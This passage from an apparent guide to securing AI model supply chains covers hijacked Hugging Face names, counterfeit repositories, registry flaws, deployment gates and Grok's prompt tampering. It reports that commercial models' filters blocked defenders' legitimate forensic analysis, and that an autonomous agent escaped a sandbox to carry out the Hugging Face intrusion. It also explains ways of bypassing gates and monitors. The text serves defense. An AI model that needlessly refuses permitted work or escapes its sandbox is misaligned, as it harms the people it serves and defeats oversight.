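A model's name alone is not enough to identify it. Names on Hugging Face combine the publisher's account name with the model's name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name, recreate the model's old address and upload different files there. Programs that downloaded the model by name would then get the new files.

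If the publisher has deleted everything, programs that load the model fail with an error, which warns users. A transfer is harder to spot. When one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so old programs keep working. If the buyer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and those programs load the stranger's files without interruption.

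Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both cloud platforms offered models from Hugging Face, and the researchers found several whose publishers no longer existed. On each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. This was a container with limited reach on Google's platform, while on Microsoft's they gained the environment's permissions. They removed the code afterwards.

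They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim, and several such models on Kaggle. Users of a well-known cloud catalogue therefore still need to check a model's publisher, because the catalogue may supply whatever Hugging Face now hosts under that name. Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models with missing publishers and blocked their deployment. In September 2025, the two researchers wrote that the wider risk still existed.

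Pinning the revision stops this attack because the stranger's repository does not contain the old revision, so the download fails. But a failed download can stop a release, so the company also needs its own copy of the model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend both measures. They also advise searching code for model names in unexpected places such as default values and comments, since an engineer may copy an old example without checking who owns the name now.

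### Counterfeit models in 2026

An attacker can also imitate a trusted name instead of taking over an abandoned one. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository included a program that fetched password-stealing malware for Windows. It had more than 200,000 downloads and was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories before the site removed it, so its popularity was not a reliable sign of safety.

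A larger group of counterfeits came to light in October. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, as Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported for a Russian security news site. Most of the repositories' downloads went to one of them:

| Pluto Security's findings | |
|---|---|
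| Malicious repositories | 31 |
| Accounts | 7 |
| Total downloads | More than 32,000 |
| Downloads of the most popular repository, to 28 October | 28,412 |
| Estimated earnings in the main cryptocurrency wallet | About $5,000 |

The campaign began in September. The attacker passed the repositories off as small test versions of Qwen2, an open language model, and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular one, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the Linux operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

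Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag the main repository because, Antipov explains, they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was ordinary Python code with harmful behavior. Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One later version could break out of its container and take over the host server. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

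The researchers warn against treating the 28,412 downloads as a count of infected servers. Automated systems can download a model many times, and the script ran only if the user had allowed custom code. The $5,000 suggests modest success. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

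The intake steps would have stopped both counterfeits, because a colleague could confirm in a minute that neither account belonged to the organisation whose model it imitated. Checking only the name would be weaker, since "qwen2-tiny" is a plausible name for a small Qwen2.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Even a careful customer depends on the public site's security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of its production systems that the company detected earlier that week.

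The intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and the intruder used two weaknesses in that process to run code on one of the machines. One involved a dataset's custom loading code, and the other a template in a dataset's configuration. Similar features make some model files dangerous. From that machine, the intruder took control of the underlying server and collected credentials for cloud services and computing clusters. It used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

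An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole campaign, taking many thousands of separate actions across many short-lived isolated environments. Hugging Face detected it with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

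The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

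Hugging Face said in its first statement that it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's technology escaped a sandbox and broke into another company. It also reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July.

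Hugging Face verified its own containers and packages, but for the public models it hosts, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. This is understandable because the site has millions of repositories, and only the publishers know what most of them should contain. A company with a mirror could check its own models for changes. Ana would download the same revision of her base model again and compare its digests with those recorded before July. If they matched, she would know that nobody had altered the public copy of that revision since she first fetched it.

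### Flaws in registry software

The company's own registry can have the same kind of trouble. Artifactory, made by JFrog, is a widely used program for storing packages, containers and models. Between 27 July and 28 August 2026, JFrog published 43 security advisories for it, one rated critical and 17 high. Several describe ways around the permissions that a release depends on:

| What should be restricted | Class of flaw | JFrog's rating |
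|---|---|---|
| Administration | Authentication bypass that gives an outsider administrator rights | Critical |
| Adding content | Cache poisoning by someone who has not logged in | High |
| Editing metadata | Cache poisoning by a user with few permissions | High |
| Acting as another user | Impersonation by someone with a valid integration credential | High |
| Deleting | Permanent removal of protected metadata by a user with few permissions | High |
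| Promoting | Misleading promotion information from a user who can write release bundles | Medium |
| Reading | Access to restricted files by someone who has not logged in | Medium |

Attackers have exploited some of these flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers are actively exploiting the critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329. CISA added that flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, five days after JFrog published it, and added two of the high-rated flaws on 11 September.

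The fix is to upgrade to a corrected version, which JFrog has released for six release lines, from 7.111.21 to 7.161.20. The corrected versions in the older lines may not be enough. Version 7.133.29, for example, fixes the critical flaw but is still in JFrog's affected range for several other flaws, including those involving promotion and deletion. Versions 7.146.38 and 7.161.20 or later are safer.

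JFrog had already fixed its cloud service when it disclosed the critical flaw, but customers who run Artifactory themselves had to install the update. A small company that cannot patch a registry within a day or two is probably better off paying someone else to run it. It would then depend on the provider's security, as it already does for its cloud accounts. JFrog also says that OpenAI's security team found and reported previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so people who maintain such software should expect to patch more often as AI systems get better at finding flaws.

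Even a well-maintained registry can have a flaw that nobody has reported. An intruder with administrator rights holds all six permissions and can read, delete or relabel anything inside. The company can limit the damage by keeping Ben's approval records, the signing key and the production account's list of permitted digests outside the registry. The intruder could still steal triage-7's weights or delete its older versions, but could not make a new model look like one that Ben had approved.

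## The deployment gate

An intruder who takes over the registry can relabel a model or hide a failed test, but the change can affect patients only if Chloe's servers run that model. The *deployment gate* is an automated check that admits or refuses an artifact just before it would start running in production.

### The gate as a decision procedure

The gate has three inputs: the digest of a release, the attestations about that digest, and a policy, which is a list of rules. Its output is "admit" or "refuse", along with a log entry. For triage-7 the digest is that of the manifest, so it covers all six files and the serving container's digest. The policy could look like this:

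```
gate(digest, attestations, policy):
  valid  = attestations that name this digest and have a correct signature
  failed = empty list

  SIGNER      valid holds a manifest signature from the release signer
  BUILD       valid holds a build record from the approved build service
  SCAN        valid holds a clean report from the scanner, under 30 days old
  EVALUATION  valid holds results from the test service, all above the minimums
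  APPROVAL    valid holds an approval from a listed reviewer
              who is not the author named in the build record

  add the name of every rule that does not hold to failed
  decision = ADMIT if failed is empty, otherwise REFUSE
  log(time, digest, policy version, decision, failed)

if the procedure crashes or runs out of time: REFUSE
```

Each rule names the signer it expects. Otherwise, anyone who stole the scanner's key could use it to sign an approval. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against the policy first, then the files' integrity, then the content of the claims. It adds that a policy can include rules that no attestation covers, such as a ban on pickle files.

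Here are five candidates and what the gate would do with them:

| Candidate | Signer | Build | Scan | Evaluation | Approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage-7 as Ben approved it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Admit |
| A copy without its signature | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| A version quantised after evaluation | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Refuse |
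| A release approved by its own author | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Refuse |
| A release whose scan record is missing | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

Suppose the unsigned copy exists because Chloe moved triage-7 to a new folder and forgot the signature file. The model files are identical, so their digest still matches the other records. The gate still refuses the copy, because if it accepted unsigned files whenever everything else seemed right, an attacker could avoid the signature check by deleting the signature. Chloe can fix the problem in a minute by copying the missing file.

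The quantised version is the 2.5 GB copy that Chloe wanted for cheaper graphics processors. The build service made it and the scanner passed it, but nobody tested it. Ben's approval and test results are for the digest of the original, and the signing program signs only what he has approved, so the copy fails the rules on signature, approval and testing. The log should list all three failures. If it listed only the missing signature, Chloe might try to get the copy signed when it needs testing.

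In the fourth case, Ben is ill and an administrator adds Ana to the list of reviewers so that her release can go out on Friday. The signing program therefore accepts her approval, but the gate compares her name with the author in the build record and blocks the release. This check works only if the record names a person. If Ana directed an AI agent that wrote the training change under its own account, and then approved the change herself, the two names would differ and the release would pass the check. The record therefore also has to identify who directed the agent.

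The last candidate may be clean. Perhaps the scanner ran and a network fault lost its report. However, the gate cannot distinguish a lost report from a scan that never happened, and scanning again takes only minutes.

The 30-day limit on scans applies to restarts as well as new releases. On day 31, a server that restarted after a power cut could not load triage-7, and Chloe could not roll back to triage-6. The company should rescan every release it might need, perhaps weekly. Each rescan also checks old files against whatever the scanner's developers have learned since the last scan.

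### What evaluation results can support

A test score is useful as a condition of release only if it was measured on the files that will run. Ben's test service should compute the digest from the files it has loaded, because a digest copied from a form could belong to another version. This digest has to cover the whole bundle. If it covered only the weights, scores from the old chat template could be used to release a bundle with a new one. The service should also record the digest of the test questions, the version of the testing software, the settings and the number of questions.

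Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* points out that evaluations of released models usually run without security guarantees, so everyone has to trust the evaluator. Google was considering running them in trusted enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that can prove what software they ran, and signing the scores. This would make results hard to fake but would not improve the tests themselves.

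Scores are also noisy. Suppose the policy requires triage-7 to recognise at least 95% of 500 urgent test messages. For a model whose true rate is exactly 95%, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0097, or about one percentage point.

Most of its scores would fall between 93% and 97%, and it would pass about half the time. If Ana submitted four slightly different versions of such a model and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%. The chance would be lower if the versions tended to fail on the same messages. The gate checks only the version that passed, so the registry should keep failed candidates to let Ben see how many failed first.

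If triage-7 misses none of the 500 urgent messages in the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%, using the rule of three for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it might miss six urgent messages a month at a hospital that receives 1,000. This assumes that the hospital's messages resemble those in the test, which may not be true if the test contains no messages from children or in Spanish.

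The gate can therefore block a release unless its exact files reached the required scores on a specified test, under specified settings. This excludes versions that nobody tested and versions that have clearly got worse. Passing the test gives almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Nor does it establish whether 95% is good enough for a hospital, so someone has to choose the minimum score, preferably before seeing the results.

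### Where the gate can sit

The same procedure can run at several points on the way to a live server. Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and stops containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and it can check every request to create a pod in a step called *admission*.

| Position | What the gate can check | What can slip past |
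|---|---|---|
| Last step of the pipeline | All the records, before anything reaches production | Anything that someone with production access starts directly |
| Cluster admission | The container and any other digest in the request | Model files that the pod downloads after admission |
| Model download | Every byte as it arrives | Later edits on the server's disk; files that arrive by another route |
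| Model load | The bytes that the serving program is about to use | Changes in memory afterwards; anything the program fetches later |

Ana gets the fastest answer when the check runs in the pipeline, but anyone who can start a container in production can bypass it. A check at admission is much harder to avoid because every pod goes through admission, no matter who requested the pod.

Admission checks have a serious weakness for models because the weights are usually not in the container. After admission, the pod starts, a small program inside it downloads the weights from storage, and the serving program loads them. An admission check could look up the label "production" and find an approved digest, but someone could move the label to different weights before the download began.

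*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) compares ways of delivering a model on KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. Two of them pack the model into a container image, which Kubernetes either attaches to the pod as a read-only folder or runs as a helper container beside the serving program. In both cases the image's digest can appear in the request, so an admission check can tie the approval to the bytes that will arrive. The third and most common way is a plain download from storage, and no admission check can tie an approval to the bytes delivered that way.

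Kliukovkin measured the time from creating a pod to its first answer. The test ran on one rented machine with eight processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to about 130 MB per second. The models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the last being the usual size for 70 billion parameters. Each consisted of a tiny real model padded with random data. These are the median times over ten runs, or five for the largest size:

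| Route | Visible at admission | First start, 14 GB | First start, 140 GB | Later start, 14 GB | Later start, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image attached as a folder | Yes | 443 s | 76 min | 11 s | 12 s |
| Image in a helper container | Yes | 363 s | 77 min | 15 s | 16 s |
| Download from storage | No | 138 s | 39 min | 128 s | 41 min |

At the largest size, the first start on a machine takes about twice as long when the model is packed into an image as when it is downloaded from storage, because the software writes the image data to disk and then unpacks it. Later starts on that machine take seconds because it keeps a copy of the image, while a model in storage has to be downloaded again each time. The large download also ran out of memory until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit.

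The absolute times depend on the slow disk, and the test left out loading real weights onto graphics processors. Kliukovkin also wrote the code for attaching images as folders, and discloses this. Even so, the gap between 12 seconds and 41 minutes is too large for the set-up alone to explain. The faster route would suit a company that often adds servers, and it is also the one an admission check can inspect.

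Some companies will keep downloading models from storage, and they need a check at the point of download. Kliukovkin found that computing SHA-256 while the data arrived added less than 0.1% to the time of a 140 GB download, because the processor hashes faster than the disk writes. Hashing the files afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything again. Verification therefore delays the start of large models mainly when the files are hashed after the download. These figures exclude the time needed to check a signature, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

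### Tools that check signatures

Publishers such as NVIDIA now sign their models, but Kliukovkin found that enforcement on the serving side "remains manual". Someone has to run the verification command or write a script to run it. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download program, with a choice between a fixed digest and a required signature. The proposal was still under review in July.

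The open-source tools Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller verify the signatures of container images at admission. They could cover a model packed into an image, but they need custom settings to find the image reference when Kubernetes attaches the image as a folder.

For models stored as ordinary files, the closest existing tool is the model-validation-operator, which Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces. At admission, it adds a container to the pod to verify the model's signature before the serving program may start. If verification fails, the pod does not start. Sigstore described the tool as an alpha version, and Red Hat has since listed it in its product catalogue.

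The operator checks a new pod only if it carries a particular label. If Chloe forgets the label, triage-7 starts without verification, as would an attacker's model in an unlabeled pod. The company needs a second admission rule that refuses any production pod without the label. The operator checks files that are already in a folder attached to the pod. It does not account for KServe's own download step, so installing it on a KServe cluster could leave the downloaded models unchecked.

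### Between the check and the load

If the check finishes at 9:00:00 and the serving program opens the weight files at 9:00:40, anyone who can write to the folder has 40 seconds to replace them. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In a pod, the replacement could come from another container that shares the folder, or from an administrator who opens a command line inside a running container.

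The gap can last much longer than 40 seconds. Kubernetes runs the verifying container when the pod starts, but not when only the serving program crashes and restarts. If triage-7's server crashes three weeks later, it reloads whatever is in the folder at that point. Kliukovkin's proposal attaches the folder to the serving program as read-only, so that program can't change the files, but anything else in the pod with write access still can.

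Checking at the moment of loading is better, and CoSAI recommends verifying the model just before it moves from disk into memory, as well as after the download. The serving program would read each block of the file once, hash it and keep that same block in memory. If it hashed the file and then opened it again, the file could change between the check and the load. Sentry checks even later, hashing the weights on the graphics processor after they arrive there.

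All of this assumes that a server loads one model and keeps it. Red Hat notes that many machine-learning systems stream weights, swap individual layers or use outside vocabularies while they run. A gate that runs at start-up does not check these files. Chloe's server could pass every check on Monday and fetch different layers on Tuesday without restarting.

The simplest answer for triage-7 is to forbid loading files on request. Chloe turns off every option that allows it, and the network lets the servers reach only the production copy. A company that needs the feature should treat each new file as a release and have the server call the same gate procedure before using it. The gate should check the digest of the combination that includes the new file.

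### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a gate of this kind for years on Borg, the system that manages its servers. In a white paper, Google (2019) describes the gate, called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), as protection against insiders and against attackers who use an employee's stolen credentials.

According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, every service on Borg must have its own policy. By default a policy has three requirements:

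- Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The build system made the program from code in a specified part of Google's repository, which generally means that a second engineer reviewed it.
- The settings went through the same review, including the options typed on the command line.

The last requirement addresses a problem that many gates don't check for. Chloe's serving-settings file can substitute another tokenizer or template, so a gate that checked only the container and weights would admit a harmful release made entirely of approved files.

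When someone asks Borg to start a program, its central controller checks with BAB before issuing the certificate that the program uses to identify itself to other services. A program that fails the check gets no certificate and does not start, even if the person asking is otherwise allowed to start programs. The gate therefore also controls access to data. The triage-7 company could do the equivalent by giving the message database password only to servers that have passed the gate. A model that started without passing would then be unable to read patients' messages.

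At least once a day, BAB rechecks programs that may still be running against the current policy and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

Lees and Chuvakin (2025) write in *How Google Does It* that Google first ran the policies in dry-run mode, which logs what the gate would have refused but still admits it. This exposed existing problems, such as outdated software, without interrupting production, but it also left the operations team spending more time fixing violations than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the policies on new projects after a brief trial to check that the rules are right.

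Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to begin with a dry run. They would then require only that the trusted build system signed the software, and add scans and approvals later. A dry run makes sense for a company that has fifty models in production and doesn't know how many would fail. The triage-7 company has one model, so it could do a dry run for one release and enforce the gate from the next. It should set the enforcement date in advance, because a gate in dry-run mode blocks nothing and can easily be left that way for a year.

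Google turned BAB's main concepts into SLSA in 2021. Its white paper on AI supply chains describes work to sign a record linking each model to the account that trained it, so that an insider could not change the weights without detection. Google was still adopting this when it wrote the paper, and found the higher SLSA levels hard to reach because training is long and difficult to isolate. BAB makes an exception for machine-learning code that engineers change repeatedly while experimenting. Google says it has other controls for this code but does not describe them.

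All of these accounts come from Google, and none includes figures on how many attacks BAB has stopped or how often it blocks a legitimate release. They do show that a gate can work at the scale of Borg, which starts more than four billion containers a week. Google attributes part of this success to using one code repository, one build system and one way to deploy. Most companies lack this uniformity, though a small company can still choose it.

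### When the gate cannot decide

Sooner or later the gate itself will break, or lose its connection to the service that stores the attestations. It then has to refuse everything (*fail closed*) or admit everything (*fail open*). The common tools differ:

| Tool | If the check cannot finish |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission checks, by default | Refuse |
| OPA Gatekeeper 3.17, by default | Admit, and rely on a later audit |
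| Google's hosted Kubernetes service with Binary Authorization | Admit, and write a "fail open" log entry |
| Block's gate | Refuse after 10 seconds |

The second row comes from OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, documentation for a popular tool that enforces policies on Kubernetes. The third comes from Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*, which describes what happens when the checking service is unavailable or too slow. A customer who has read about BAB might well assume that the hosted product blocks the deployment in this case, so the audit logs are worth checking for these events.

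A gate that fails open allows a deployment when it cannot complete a check. An attacker could then deploy an unapproved model without forging a signature, by overloading the checking service or deleting the signature stored next to the model. Kliukovkin therefore argues that the gate must refuse on every kind of error, and accepts that someone who controls the storage could stop new servers from starting.

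A rough sum suggests how little failing closed costs. Suppose the gate is down 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and each of Chloe's eight servers restarts once a week. That makes 416 starts a year, of which

416 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4

would happen during an outage, or one every two to three years. Servers that are already running carry on. The sum assumes that outages and restarts are unrelated, which is too kind, since one power fault could stop both the servers and the gate. The company can reduce that risk by keeping copies of the attestations, the policy and the public keys in the production account, so that the gate needs no outside service to reach a decision.

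*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a large financial company, made a strict gate bearable. The gate verifies the signature of every container image at admission, and the whole request must finish within 10 seconds. It refuses the image whether the failure is permanent, such as a wrong signature, or temporary, such as a busy registry. It caches permanent failures for an hour but doesn't cache temporary ones, so that the next attempt can succeed.

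The gate also stores the results of successful checks under the image's full name. This is safe if the name includes a digest, as in Block's example, but not if it ends in a label that can be moved to another image. Kliukovkin's rule is to store such results by digest, never by address.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* distinguishes checks that edit a request from checks that only accept or reject it. It advises letting the editing checks fail open and using the other kind to inspect the final request. Sigstore's operator is an editing check because it adds the verifying container. If a company followed only the first half of the advice, a fault in the operator would let pods start without verification. The company therefore also needs a separate rule that refuses any production pod without the verifying container.

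If a strict gate runs on the cluster it protects and its machine fails, the cluster may also refuse to start a replacement because no gate is running to approve it. Kubernetes recommends exempting the area where the gate runs from its checks. Anyone who can start programs in that area can then bypass the gate, so almost nobody should have that permission. Mistakes in configuring the gate can affect many teams. Venafi describes how a misconfigured policy check caused an incident on a shared development cluster during an upgrade.

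### Emergency overrides

Suppose triage-7 starts marking chest pain as "routine" at two in the morning. Chloe's best option is to roll back to triage-6, which needs no override if the company has kept triage-6's scans current. Preparing for a rollback this way removes the most likely reason to bypass the gate.

Some emergencies will still need a bypass, for example if the gate has failed or the current and previous versions share a dangerous fault. Google allows engineers to start unreviewed code on Borg with an emergency flag. They have to give a reason, which Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. BAB also notifies the central security team and the service's owners. On Google's hosted Kubernetes service, a label in the pod's description bypasses the gate and leaves a log entry.

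Google Cloud's *Shifting left on security* recommends that an override suspend only some of the checks, for a short time or a single action. For triage-7 it could work like this:

1. Chloe requests an override for one digest, and gives a reason.
2. Someone else on an emergency list confirms it by phone and approves it from their own account.
3. The gate waives the scan and evaluation rules for that digest for 24 hours. It still requires a signature and a build record.
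4. Every engineer gets an alert.
5. On the next working day, Ben puts the release through the full procedure. If it fails, Chloe removes it.

An override that one person can use alone undoes the separation of duties, because an attacker with Chloe's account would only need to declare an emergency. An override that turns the gate off is worse, since other releases can get through while it is off and people may forget to turn it back on. Tying the override to one digest keeps the gate on for every other release, so nobody has to remember to re-enable it.

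The company should also count its overrides. One a year is probably an emergency, but weekly overrides mean that some rule is too slow or wrong, and that engineers have learned to enter "urgent" as the reason.

### Who may change the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can admit any model by adding their own key as a trusted signer or deleting all the rules. In LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, in October, the attacker did much the same by turning off branch protection. Google treats changes to a BAB policy as code changes, which need review. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend keeping the policy, the settings that determine whose attestations count, and the attestations themselves in separate cloud projects.

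At the triage-7 company, Chloe can propose a policy change and Ben can approve it. Ana should have no part in it, because the policy checks her models. The cluster's settings need the same protection, since someone who can remove the gate from the admission process can bypass its rules without editing them. Kliukovkin adds that a team should not be able to relax the policy for its own part of the cluster.

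Google Cloud advises keeping policies in their own repository with automated tests, because one faulty policy file can affect many systems. The five candidates in the table above would make a good first set of test cases. After every policy change, a program submits all five to the gate and confirms that it admits the first and refuses the other four. Block runs similar tests on each proposed change to its gate, using images that are unsigned, signed with the wrong key or built by the wrong system. Such tests catch edits that make a rule pass everything, which engineers would otherwise not notice because nothing is blocking their work.

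Adding rules helps less if one failure can defeat several of them. Lees and Chuvakin point out that an attacker who takes over the scanner still has to satisfy the other rules, but this is true only if the other signing keys are stored away from the scanner.

### Old approvals and new flaws

An approval is based on what the approvers knew at the time. Suppose triage-7 has been running for three months when researchers report a serious flaw in a library inside its container. Every digest still matches and every signature is still valid, so the gate will admit the release again at the next restart.

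The company can deal with restarts by adding triage-7's digest to a list of refused releases, which the gate checks first. Retired versions belong on the list too, because their signatures stay valid. Kliukovkin adds that the policy should name the model and, where possible, the version to accept, so that the gate refuses other products even if their signatures are genuine.

Servers that are already running are harder to handle because they have already passed the gate. A daily check like Google's would find them. BAB then notifies the owners, who decide whether to stop them. This seems right for triage-7 too, since an automatic shutdown could leave the hospital's messages unsorted.

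Chloe should look for a replacement for triage-7 before she adds anything to the list, because triage-6 may well use the same library. If she blocked both versions and a power fault restarted the servers, none of them would return to service. If attackers are already using the flaw, she may have to stop the service anyway, so the hospital needs to have agreed beforehand that nurses will read the messages in the meantime. For a lesser flaw, she can leave triage-7 running, set a date after which the gate will block it, and have Ana and Ben prepare a version with the corrected library before then.

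## Controlling prompts, settings and rollout

The gate checks a release when it starts, but a running service also depends on settings that its operators can change within minutes. They often do so on a web page whose values the servers reread every few seconds. These changes require no build or restart, so the gate never checks them, even though they can alter how an approved model behaves.

| Setting | What it controls | A harmful change to triage-7 |
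|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation | An added line tells the model to treat chest pain in young patients as routine |
| Filter threshold | How dangerous a reply must look before a filter withholds it | Bad advice reaches patients |
| Tool permissions | What the model may do in other systems | The model can cancel appointments as well as read them |
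| Routing rules | Which version answers which user | A tenth of the messages go to an untested model |
| Feature switches | Which parts of the product are on | Urgent messages stop going to a nurse |

### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Its system prompt caused three public incidents in 2025.

In February, users noticed a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a post in which Babuschkin wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. Babuschkin also said the system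 was working as it should because xAI let users read the prompt, but that description is generous, since the public was the first to review the change.

The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. xAI did not say who had done it, how, or when it reversed the change, though Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that it had done so by the time of its statement on 15 May.

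xAI promised three controls: it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The third incident came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran upstream of the X bot, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. xAI then removed the old code and said it had restructured the system.

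xAI says it tested the bot's prompt before releasing changes. But testing the prompt file doesn't cover lines that other code adds afterwards, so both the review and the record need to cover the final text sent to the model.

xAI has partly kept its promise to publish. As Willison pointed out, the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history, and xAI was updating the public copy by hand. A few days later, Willison (2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok 4's prompt and posted the new text on GitHub. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only xAI and Anthropic, of eight developers, were publishing system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, gives December 2025 as the last update to xAI's repository. Either xAI left those prompts alone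 for at least five months or the public copy had gone out of date, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

There is no good public evidence on whether xAI has kept its promise to enforce review. The July fault came from a code update, so it does not show that an employee bypassed prompt review again. xAI did not say in its account whether anyone had reviewed that code.

The July timeline points to a weakness in the monitoring. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but the bot stayed on until the afternoon. The replies may have been rare overnight, but a monitoring team still needs the authority to switch a bot off before anyone has found the cause.

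### Reviewing settings like code

The May change would have failed if Grok's servers had accepted only prompts that carried a valid approval. Booth and colleagues put "configuration as code", meaning settings kept in files that programs apply, under the same task as source code (PS.1.1). Their examples include tracking every change to the account that made it. For triage-7, the company can move all its live settings into the serving-settings file, which the signed manifest already covers. A change would then go through these steps:

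1. Chloe edits the file and gives a reason.
2. The test service runs the whole release bundle with the new value.
3. Ben approves or rejects the change.
4. If he approves it, the signing program signs a new manifest, and the gate checks it.
5. The servers load the new settings from the signed file and refuse settings from anywhere else.
6. Every minute, a separate program compares the settings in use on each server with the approved ones.

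The last step is to check for *drift*, which is any difference between what the company approved and what is running. The program has to read the values in the server's memory, because an administrator's command can override the file without changing it. It also has to write the values in a fixed format before hashing them. Otherwise 0.8 and 0.80 would produce different digests, and engineers would soon start ignoring alerts because so many were false.

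Prompts need more care because they often contain parts that change, such as today's date. The server can assemble a prompt for a fixed test date and an invented patient, and the drift program can compare its digest with the one Ben approved. This would have exposed the extra lines in Grok's July prompt, provided the test used the same code as real messages.

### A threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.98

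Suppose a small second model gives each of triage-7's replies a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain dangerous advice. A reply that scores 0.8 or more goes to a nurse instead of the patient. The nurses complain that most of the replies they receive are harmless, so Chloe proposes raising the threshold to 0.98. With invented figures, the review record looks like this:

| Review record | |
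|---|---|
| Change | Reply-filter threshold, 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Proposed by | Chloe, Tuesday 10:05 |
| Reason | Too many harmless replies go to nurses |
| Test | 200 replies that doctors had judged dangerous |
| Caught at 0.80 | 188 |
| Caught at 0.98 | 121 |
| Decision | Ben rejects the change, Tuesday 14:30 |
| Approved settings digest | `0f6b`, unchanged |

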